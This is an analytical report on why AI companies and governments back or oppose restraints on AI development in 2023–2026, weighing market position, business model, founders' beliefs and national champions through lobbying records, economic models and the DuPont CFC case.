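# Why AI developers and governments support or oppose restraint: market position, business model, beliefs and national champions, 2023–2026

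## Which positions on AI restraint need explaining?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have argued with governments and with one another over how far to limit that work. Some have asked for laws binding them, others have spent large sums to stop such laws, and a few have done both. Governments have also been divided. The European Union wrote a general law on AI while some of its largest members tried to loosen it, and California legislated on AI safety while Congress considered barring states from doing so.

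Restraint here means any limit on building or releasing AI models, from a duty to publish safety plans to a cap on the pace of development. It is binding when a law or an agreement with penalties enforces it. A company's own promise is voluntary, so the company can withdraw it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds the companies had set.

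### Models, weights and who is ahead

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) keep the weights of their best models private and charge for access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) explains that an open-weight model is one that anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Meta has published weights, as have DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France.

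A developer that sells access to its model through an API can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers, but one that has published its weights can't do this to people running their own copies, who can also remove the safeguards. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that still circulates widely even though its distributors withdrew it after people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material.

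Relative position is how far an actor's best models lead or trail its rivals'. A leading developer has a model at or near the frontier, while a trailing developer's best model is clearly behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the gap at no more than a few months between American companies, and rarely more than six to twelve months between those companies and Chinese ones, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With gaps this short, rankings go out of date quickly, so any claim that a company took a stance because it was behind needs a date. For example, DeepSeek had no model at the top-ten frontier when the Future of Life Institute chose companies from a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026, but it released a new model after the cut-off.

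### Five kinds of restraint

Disclosure duties restrict developers the least. They require a developer to publish how it manages severe risks and to report serious incidents, but it may still release whatever it likes. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, imposes duties of this kind.

Testing or licensing before release gives somebody outside the company a say in whether a model is released. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei used a June 2026 essay to propose mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and to propose letting the government block a model. He published a draft legislative proposal on testing alongside the essay.

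Liability rules determine who pays when a model causes harm. They don't have to forbid anything in advance, but a company that expects to pay will be more careful about what it releases.

Limits on pace or computing power restrict development itself. They include a pause in training, a ceiling on the computing power used for a training run, and a rule that no developer passes a given level of capability until its safeguards have caught up. Pacing, the milder form, means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a statement that appears in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort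 to build the technical and legal tools for pacing. OpenAI's later version, described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at successive thresholds of capability.

Finally, some limits fall only on others. A company that publishes no weights loses nothing directly from a curb on open-weight models, and an American developer may gain from a ban on selling advanced chips to China. A single proposal can combine such limits with ones that also bind the company proposing them. In July 2026, when American companies were petitioning against curbs on open weights, Amodei denied ever having wanted a ban and offered three measures instead, listed in the newsletter *Cui Bono*: tighter chip export controls, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and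 mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two mainly burden Anthropic's competitors, but the tests would bind Anthropic too. Headlines such as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) put the company on the same side as Nvidia, the chipmaker that led the petition, which was accurate on the narrow question of a blanket ban.

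Many proposals combine several kinds of restraint. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the federal law that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 would combine public incident reports, compulsory testing with a power to ban a release, and independent assessors working inside the companies. It would also block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety gains. Saying that a company "supports regulation" is therefore almost useless without specifying which kind.

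Preemption means that a federal law stops US states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same matter, so the dispute over it is about who may impose restraint. It could increase restraint if the federal rules are strong, but if there are none, it removes the states' rules without replacing them. Someone can also want a federal law without wanting preemption. According to Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal rules as a floor and opposes broad preemption.

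### The record in brief

Most of the evidence comes from seven episodes. Constantin (2026) covers the open-weight petition in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* covers the first slowdown proposals.

| Date | Episode | Restraint at issue | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Pace | An open letter asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4; Elon Musk signed, and no leading developer stopped. |
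| May 2023 | US Senate hearing | Licensing | Altman asked senators for an agency to license the most powerful models. |
| Late 2023 | EU dispute over foundation models | Disclosure and testing | France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for general-purpose models; the European Parliament held out for them. |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Testing and liability | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill and Musk backed it, according to the Future of Life Institute; the governor vetoed it. |
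| 2025 | SB 53 and preemption | Disclosure, and who may require it | Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which became law; OpenAI, Google and Meta favoured preemption, which Transformer reported out of the defence bill in December. |
| July 2026 | Open-weight dispute | Limits on others | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others defended open weights, Constantin reported; OpenAI signed within days and Anthropic did not. |
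| September to November 2026 | Slowdown proposals | Pace | Amodei, Altman and Musk backed slowing down and President Trump rejected it, Homeland Security Newswire reported; Anthropic then delayed a training run. |

Several of these lines sit awkwardly together. OpenAI's chief executive asked for licences in 2023 and his company fought a testing bill a year later. Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, supported the pause letter and SB 1047, and he also gave the open-weight petition his "full support". Four explanations compete to make sense of such a record:

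- Relative position: a developer's stance depends on how far it leads or trails, because a rule may cost its competitors more than it costs the developer itself, an advantage known as raising rivals' costs.
- Business model: API sellers can live with rules that developers of open-weight models cannot meet, while firms that sell a complement (a product such as chips, cloud computing or advertising, which sells better when models are cheap and plentiful) want models to spread.
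- Beliefs: founders who think that AI could cause a catastrophe ask for restraint even when it costs their companies something.
- National champions: governments resist binding rules that would hurt a domestic company they favour for economic or strategic reasons.

Critics often attribute the companies' positions to their relative position and accuse them of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve an industry or firm rather than the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" and believes that some large companies use them to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller competitors. Mistral is one of those smaller competitors, so Mensch could also be suspected of arguing from self-interest.

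### How to tell what a company wants

A stance is an actor's position on one restraint. The evidence for it comes from the actor's statements, registered positions, votes, money and conduct, which are not always consistent.

SB 1047 shows how much the form of a statement matters. Companies can state a formal position on a California bill in a letter to the legislature. On SB 1047, Anthropic registered "support if amended", Google "oppose unless amended" and Meta "concerns". Neither Anthropic nor Google backed the bill as it then stood. Anthropic offered support in return for changes, whereas Google offered at most to end its opposition. Both positions applied only to that draft. After lawmakers softened the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. Musk posted on X that California "should probably pass" the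 bill. His post told the public more plainly where he stood, but it proposed no changes for lawmakers to negotiate over.

Public statements may also understate what a company opposes in private. In 2023, the year of Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI lobbied EU officials to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. It also pressed for delayed transparency duties and less liability, according to the Future of Life Institute. *Questions for labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls such lobbying inconsistent with OpenAI's public statements. That judgment is a little hasty, since a company could honestly want licences for far stronger future systems and light rules for the ones it already sells. But the public heard only the request for licences until journalists uncovered the lobbying, and any lobbying that never leaks is missing from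 the public record.

Trade associations make it easier for companies to oppose restraint privately. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed Illinois's frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, so its members Google and Meta could benefit from a campaign without signing anything. But it can also be wrong to assume that a member shares its association's position, because an association's letter is a compromise and that member may have argued against it. Consultations can also leave gaps in the public record. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google publicised their submissions, but Meta did not (Meyer, 2025, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*).

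Lobbying spending is better evidence of how hard companies are trying to influence policy than of which policies they want. AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). These totals cover far more than safety rules (OpenAI's filing included copyright and cloud computing), and a company may spend to strengthen a bill or to defeat it.

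Donations to political groups with a declared aim are easier to interpret. Anthropic has committed $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for government safeguards, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded, has raised more than $125 million and opposes compulsory testing before release. But OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company does not fund any such group directly, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Whether Brockman's politics count as OpenAI's position is therefore a matter of judgment.

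The best evidence of a motive is a costly signal, an act that someone without that motive would not take because they would have to give up too much. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay a training run by at least six weeks may be one. That depends on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, and most of what outsiders know about that comes from Anthropic.

### Two records of company advocacy

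Two compilations gather much of this evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, includes in its index an indicator called "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations". Its staff collect public statements, consultation submissions, testimony, trade-association membership and work on technical standards, and arrange them by company and by law. The evidence in the 2026 edition runs to 3 June. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, has a page on company advocacy that covers state bills, preemption, the EU's AI Act, political spending and companies' own policy proposals. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it misses everything in the last two lines of the table. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, an earlier compilation by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, was based on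 nine person-hours of screening and gathered only proposals that three developers had voiced support for, so it leaves out opposition.

The two records sometimes disagree about the same conduct. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53, while AI Lab Watch lists it as opposing the bill. OpenAI had written to California's governor against a "patchwork of state rules", and the institute filed that letter under preemption. AI Lab Watch's reading seems better, because the letter urged California not to add its own requirements when the state was considering doing so. The institute credits Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with "cautious support" for the final text of SB 1047, while AI Lab Watch lists the company as neutral. Amodei's letter is hedged enough to fit either description.

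The index's grades do not measure stances either. Seven experts grade whole domains, with no fixed weights, and policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the domain on information sharing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a B- there, although OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill and Google's trade association had fought it. The scale also counts advocacy of stronger safety standards as a merit. This matches the position of the Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2023 pause letter and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation early in 2026. The index's dated entries are more useful than its grades for testing explanations.

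Those entries are thinnest outside the large American companies. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 table, the compilers found no public information for nine of the 21 cells, six of them for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The 2026 entry for Mistral contains only a 2025 remark that the EU's rules were in a "workable state". It doesn't mention the fight of late 2023, in which Mistral lobbied its own government. Nvidia and Microsoft have no entries because the index grades model developers. Governments have none either, so their stances have to be taken from votes, vetoes, orders and negotiating papers.

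## What does each explanation predict, and how can they be told apart?

A company that fears a catastrophe and a company that wants to burden its competitors can lobby for the same rule. To tell them apart, we need to know who gains from which rule. Most of the theory on this comes from older industries such as airlines, oil and aluminium, and some comes from a small model of an AI race.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

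George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries try to use the government's power to compel people, and that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry might seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, help in fixing prices, or rules that affect substitutes and complements. Barriers are usually worth more than subsidies, because new entrants would claim a share of the money. Stigler's example of a barrier was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. He also noted that butter producers want less margarine, a substitute, and more bread, a complement. Similarly, a chip company wants more AI models because they complement its chips.

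Stigler's evidence for his thesis was mixed. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Stigler found stricter limits where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks. But limits were also looser where roads were better, as they would have been if legislatures cared only about road damage. An anniversary essay in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a softer version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which rules with real benefits can still favour large firms. For example, established drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe more easily than small innovators can. An advantage for the leader therefore doesn't prove that a rule is useless or that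 its supporters are insincere.

Stigler also thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. If AI laws follow the same pattern, they will tend to spare small developers, and leading developers will gain less from them.

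*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models when a costly rule is profitable for a dominant firm with many small competitors. The rule raises the small firms' cost per unit, so they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. If a rule adds $1 to its cost per unit and lets it charge $3 more, it earns $2 more on every unit. The gain shrinks if customers can easily stop buying. A compulsory product standard may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing, and unlike a price war, it doesn't require a period of losses.

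Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that this theory mostly concerns costs that grow with each unit sold. A safety report or an outside test of an AI model costs about the same however many customers the model has. Such a fixed cost hurts a small competitor only if it makes the competitor release late, leave the market or never enter it. Anyone who says that a safety law raises rivals' costs should therefore be able to say which sales the rivals would lose.

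Suppose two firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls steadily as total output rises. If a rule adds *c₁* to the first firm's cost per unit and *c₂* to the second's, the first firm's profit is (*α* − 2*c₁* + *c₂*)²/9, where *α* measures the size of the market. The first firm therefore gains from the rule only if *c₂* is more than twice *c₁*. The rule can never benefit both firms, and if each added cost is less than twice the other, both lose and have reason to oppose it.

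American climate politics gives this theory some support. When the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions in 2009, the aluminium producer Alcoa backed it, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico. Across 8,216 listed companies, a firm was more likely to lobby for the bill if more of its competitors were in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity. This is only a correlation, but public relations alone can't easily explain it, since every firm could have used the good publicity. The theory also implies that helping the high-cost firm comply can weaken the law, because its competitor then has less reason to lobby for it.

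Bruce Yandle, an economist who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added the moral supporters. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) he observed that Baptists support laws closing bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, while bootleggers support the same laws because the bars compete with them. He had seen something similar in the late 1970s, when he reviewed proposed federal rules and some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly ones. The bootleggers' profit is not evidence about whether the Baptists are sincere. The distinction is harder to apply to AI because the same company, or even the same person, can be both bootlegger and Baptist.

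### How position changes the answer from rule to rule

Different rules take sales from different firms, so the relative-position explanation doesn't predict that leaders will favour regulation in general and trailing firms will oppose it. The profit figures in this table are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | Leader | Trailing firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule A: tests and paperwork before release** | | |
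| Cost of complying | −4 | −4 |
| Change in sales | +6 | −8 |
| Total | **+2** | **−12** |
| **Rule B: a cap on capability** | | |
| Cost of complying | −4 | −4 |
| Change in sales | −15 | +5 |
| Total | **−19** | **+1** |

Under Rule A, the trailing firm has fewer staff to run the tests, so it releases late and loses 8 in sales. The leader gains 6 of that and ends slightly better off. Under Rule B, the leader can't sell the better model it was about to finish. Some of its customers stop paying extra for a model that is no longer much better and switch to the trailing firm. A leader that cares only about profit would support A and oppose B, and a trailing firm would do the opposite.

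The leader gains from Rule A only if it wins enough of the trailing firm's lost sales. If it won 3 of those sales instead of 6, it would lose 1 overall and oppose the rule. If lawmakers exempted the trailing firm, no sales would move and the leader would still pay 4. Whether a leader still supports a bill after lawmakers add such an exemption therefore helps tell the explanations apart.

The firms that a rule burdens can also change over time. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power, covers only the most advanced models at first. As the technology advances, the threshold also covers smaller firms, which may be unable to comply, so a law that once burdened only the leaders comes to resemble Rule A.

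### Why two leaders may ask for the same law

The clash between leading and trailing firms explains little about how two evenly matched companies behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability score and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing to another.

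Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of *s*. To catch up, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which then becomes its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Catching up isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader can take precautions only up to that level without giving the second team a reason to catch up. At the maximum enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.5 would reduce that chance to 50%. Halving the enmity while keeping the lead at 0.2 would reduce it to 60%.

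In the model, a company with a long lead can be careful on its own without losing its lead, while one with a narrow lead can't. More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster, and knowing how capable the others are can raise it too. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and 67% if both know everything. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model leaves out profits, customers and governments, but it shows why a careful leader might look for an agreement.

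An example with two leaders, who can each slow down or keep racing, makes the appeal of an agreement easier to see. The payoffs are again invented, and the first number in each cell is the first leader's.

| | Second leader slows | Second leader races |
|---|---|---|
| **First leader slows** | +12, +12 | −10, +22 |
| **First leader races** | +22, −10 | 0, 0 |

Both companies would rather slow together than race together, perhaps because racing is expensive and an accident at either would hurt both. But if one slows, the other earns 22 by racing and only 12 by slowing. If one races, the other earns 0 by racing and loses 10 by slowing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down doesn't solve it because a company gains 10 by breaking the promise.

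A law that penalizes racing can solve this problem. If the penalty is more than 10, each company does better by slowing down whatever the other does, and both get 12. A chief executive with no interest in public safety could therefore sincerely ask for a law that binds both companies while refusing to slow down first. Both positions serve the company's interests under these payoffs, though critics tend to call this hypocrisy.

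The leaders would want the law only if it covered enough of their competitors, though. Suppose a third developer outside its scope would take 15 from each leader while they slowed. Each leader would end with −3, which is worse than racing. We would therefore expect leaders who ask for a slowdown to insist that it also bind trailing firms and foreign competitors, and this demand alone can't show whether they are worried about safety or market share.

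### Adding what a founder believes

So far every company has cared only about profit. Suppose now that a founder also puts a value *v* on each percentage point by which a rule lowers the chance of catastrophe. The founder supports the rule if

profit effect + *v* × (percentage points of risk removed) > 0.

Suppose *v* is 5 and Rule B, the cap, removes 4 points of risk. The leader's total rises from −19 to +1, so its founder supports the rule even though it badly hurts the company. If Rule A removes only 1 point, a worried founder at the trailing firm values that at 5 but still opposes the rule, because the total is −7. Worried founders can therefore sincerely disagree about a bill. They may also disagree about how much risk it removes.

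The term can be negative. A founder at the leading company who believes that delaying AI would cause deaths, or that a regulator would abuse its power, may oppose Rule A if the harm seems greater than the profit of 2. The beliefs explanation covers such people as well as those who fear catastrophe.

In the slowdown table, a company that slows down first loses 10 whatever its competitor does, so at the same *v* the founder would slow down first only if doing so removed more than 2 points of risk. Many worried founders would doubt that it removes that much. If the competitor carries on at full speed, the catastrophe may be nearly as likely as before, or more likely if the competitor is careless. A founder with these doubts keeps racing and asks for a law, as a founder who cares only about profit would. A founder's refusal to slow down first is therefore weak evidence of insincerity.

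The formula also assumes that the founder makes the decisions. Investors, boards and employees may value lower risk differently, and a founder who doesn't control the company can't make it give up profits for the founder's beliefs.

### What each explanation predicts

A company's business model can also make some rules impossible to meet, however much the company spends. An API seller could meet a duty to monitor users by adding staff and software, but an open-weight developer can't monitor people running their own copies, so it might have to stop publishing weights. For governments, the equivalent of profit is the health of a domestic company and the jobs and independence that officials associate with it.

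| Explanation | Expected support | Expected opposition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Leaders back duties that trailing firms struggle to meet; trailing firms back caps on leaders; close rivals back limits that bind them all | Trailing firms fight testing and paperwork; leaders fight caps that let others catch up | A company keeps its stance after gaining or losing the lead |
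| Business model | API sellers accept duties to monitor users and control access | Open-weight developers fight those duties; sellers of complements fight rules that make models scarce | Companies that earn money in the same way take opposite sides |
| Beliefs | Founders who fear catastrophe back rules that they think reduce it, even at a cost | Founders who think the danger small, or regulation worse, oppose rules that would pay them | A founder backs only the rules that also pay |
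| National champions | Governments back rules that fall on foreign firms | Governments resist rules that bind a domestic favourite | A government binds its own champion, or resists with no champion to protect |

The predictions overlap a good deal. All three company-level explanations predict that a leading API seller with a worried founder will support testing, so its support doesn't show which explanation is right.

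### Four tests

One way around this is to follow a single actor over time. If a company drops from first place to fourth while its founder and business model stay the same, a change of stance suggests that market position mattered. The electricity company Xcel Energy opposed a renewable-energy standard that Colorado voters approved in 2004. Xcel then discovered that the standard hurt its main competitors, the owners of older gas plants, far more than it hurt Xcel, and by 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter one. Most reversals are harder to explain, because the evidence of danger or the bill itself may also have changed. Complying with one law can also change a company's interests, since a company that has already paid for a testing team gains from a law that makes its competitors pay for one too.

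Comparing developers that differ in only one factor avoids some of these problems. Comparing two frontier API sellers whose founders disagree about risk would test the effect of beliefs, and comparing a leading and a trailing developer whose founders are equally worried would test the effect of market position. The matches will be rough because there are only about a dozen important AI developers and they differ in many ways.

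Costly signals show what an actor is willing to give up. In the invented example, a leader that supports Rule A reveals nothing about its beliefs, because it gains 2 from the rule. A leader that supports Rule B reveals that it values the lower risk at more than 19, but only if the rule has a real chance of passing. If the chance is 5%, the leader's expected loss from supporting the rule is only about 1, and the good publicity may be worth that much. For this reason, conduct is usually more convincing than advocacy, unless the actor gives up little, as when a company delays a model that wasn't ready anyway.

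The kind of rule an actor supports is the most widely available evidence, because companies and governments take positions on many bills. A market leader protecting its position should favor testing duties and oppose caps. A worried founder should care more about how much danger a rule removes than about who pays for it, and an open-weight developer should object most strongly to duties it can't meet. Amendments are especially useful evidence. A company that asks for lighter duties on everyone is probably trying to save money, whereas one that asks lawmakers to extend the duties to small competitors may want to burden them or may believe they are dangerous. A worried founder may also back a weak rule as a first step, so supporting a profitable rule doesn't rule out sincere concern about danger.

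### DuPont and the ban on CFCs

Advocates on both sides of the argument over AI could use the American chemical company DuPont as a precedent. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile argued against restrictions. In 1986 it supported an international limit. Governments went further in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required cuts of 50%. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions, and three weeks later the company announced it would give up CFCs altogether, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making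 Ozone Killers*.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests. CFCs had thin margins, and their price after inflation had hardly moved for over a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition because they were hard to make. But customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. Some twenty years later, a DuPont manager gave a similar account in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, calling chemicals a business where "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Patent expiry does not seem to have been a motive, though some observers have cited it. Company officials denied it, and a chronology in Smith's *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*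 (1998) puts the expiry of the CFC patents in the 1940s.

Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects the profit explanation. He says in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that DuPont and other American companies cautiously accepted something like a freeze in 1986 because of the scientific evidence, then "screamed bloody murder" at the proposal for 50% cuts. The main advances in making substitutes began in early 1988, after governments had signed the protocol. Parson traces the rumour that DuPont had a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article, which repeated as fact what executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor, had said in interviews.

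His dates rule out the secret breakthrough, but Maxwell and Briscoe don't rely on one. They say DuPont had made only limited progress on substitutes but was confident in its research. The disagreement is about why the company changed its position in 1986, and the four tests only partly help to resolve it.

DuPont's changes of position over time suggest that profit was not a sufficient motive. Around 1980, when American regulators proposed to extend their restrictions on CFCs, the chemicals were already a poor business and DuPont had identified possible substitutes. Profit alone could have led it to welcome the proposal, but it helped to organise the opposition and stopped its research on substitutes once the threat of regulation had passed. Its reversal in March 1988 is stronger evidence. The prospects for substitutes can't have improved much in three weeks, but an international scientific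 team had just reported that ozone had fallen by up to 3% since 1969 over some densely populated areas. Three senators had also recently reminded DuPont of its old promise, though its officials denied that this mattered. Smith notes that management was consistent through the earlier phases, so new leaders don't explain the changes of strategy before 1988.

The closest pair is DuPont and its European competitors, which made the same chemicals. The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols during the 1970s and European governments did not. As a result, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont had good reason to fear more domestic rules that its competitors would escape, whereas an international limit would bind them too. The European industry accepted limits only at levels that left room for growth. This fits the slowdown table, where a company wants the other side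 bound, but DuPont and its competitors also had different governments and customers, as well as different exposure to regulation.

Giving up CFCs may have been a much less costly signal than DuPont's sales suggest. The company sold $600 million of CFCs a year, about a quarter of the world's supply, but it gave no date for stopping and hoped to have replacements for refrigeration within five years. The kind of rule DuPont preferred doesn't settle its motive either. A company that wanted to create a market for substitutes could still have opposed 50% cuts, as DuPont did, because the substitutes weren't ready. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the ten that American regulators wanted, but a slow transition would have suited a cautious company as well as a greedy one.

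The prospect of selling substitutes probably made a ban tolerable to DuPont, and the science and the political pressure it created probably determined when the company would accept one. Historians have had decades to study the decision and access to the people involved, yet business schools still teach it as a puzzle. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), for example, asks why the company didn't act in the early 1970s. The records on AI companies' motives are much newer and thinner, so conclusions drawn from them deserve less confidence than people usually give them.

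### When beliefs choose the business model

AI founders often held views about AI risk before they had a product, and those views may have shaped their companies, whereas DuPont didn't choose to make CFCs because of its views on the ozone layer. A founder who fears misuse has a reason to keep model weights private and sell access through an API, while one who fears concentrated power has a reason to publish them. If the first company later supports duties to monitor users and the second opposes them, their business models will seem to explain the disagreement, even though the founders' beliefs produced both the business models and the stances.

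Comparing companies can't separate the effect of beliefs from that of business model if the two always vary together. For example, five companies with founders worried about AI risk might sell API access and support a rule, while five with unworried founders publish their model weights and oppose it. Comparing only companies with the same business model would make beliefs look less important than they were, because it leaves out any influence beliefs had through the choice of business model.

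A company's relative position can also result from its founders' beliefs. Someone who thinks that safety research needs the most capable models will try to build a leading company, and someone who thinks the race itself is the danger may never start one. Financial interests can also shape beliefs. People who earn their living from open weights have a motive to think warnings about misuse are exaggerated, while people whose company would benefit from a licensing law have a motive to believe them. Each company may also attract employees who already agree with it.

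The most useful cases are therefore those where beliefs and business interests predict different positions, such as when a founder worried about AI publishes model weights, or when a company changes its business model while its founder's views stay the same. Founders' writing from before they had a company to protect is also valuable, because no commercial interest could have shaped it.

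## Does being ahead or behind predict a developer's stance?

If relative position drives stances, a company that rises or falls in the rankings should start asking governments for something different. To check this, we need to know who was ahead when a company took its stance, and by how much.

### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, becoming the first of 17 models to lead between February 2024 and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

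The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having "changed hands 17 times", which makes the order of the companies sound less stable than it was. Often one OpenAI model replaced another. By Epoch's scores and release dates, only about eight of the 17 changes passed the lead to a different company, and OpenAI had the top model more than three-quarters of the time. Some changes were also smaller than the margin of error. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, though either score could have been wrong by several points.

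Even eight changes of leader in 28 months are too many for stances to follow. A bill can take most of a year to pass, and a company that has hired lobbyists, found allies and made public promises can't easily reverse itself in seven weeks. So if relative position explains a developer's stance, it must be because the developer belongs to a leading group, any of which might have the best model next.

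Any boundary for this group is somewhat arbitrary, but half a year behind the best model is reasonable, and that time can be converted into points. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Half a year is therefore about 7 points since September 2024 and about 3 points before then. These conversions are crude. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, which Epoch AI equates to four months, although a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

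The index also misses models that a company has built but not released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so for four months it knew its real lead was larger than the public one. In spring 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities before its public release, and Epoch has no score for that model. A company's lobbyists presumably know about such models when they decide what to ask for.

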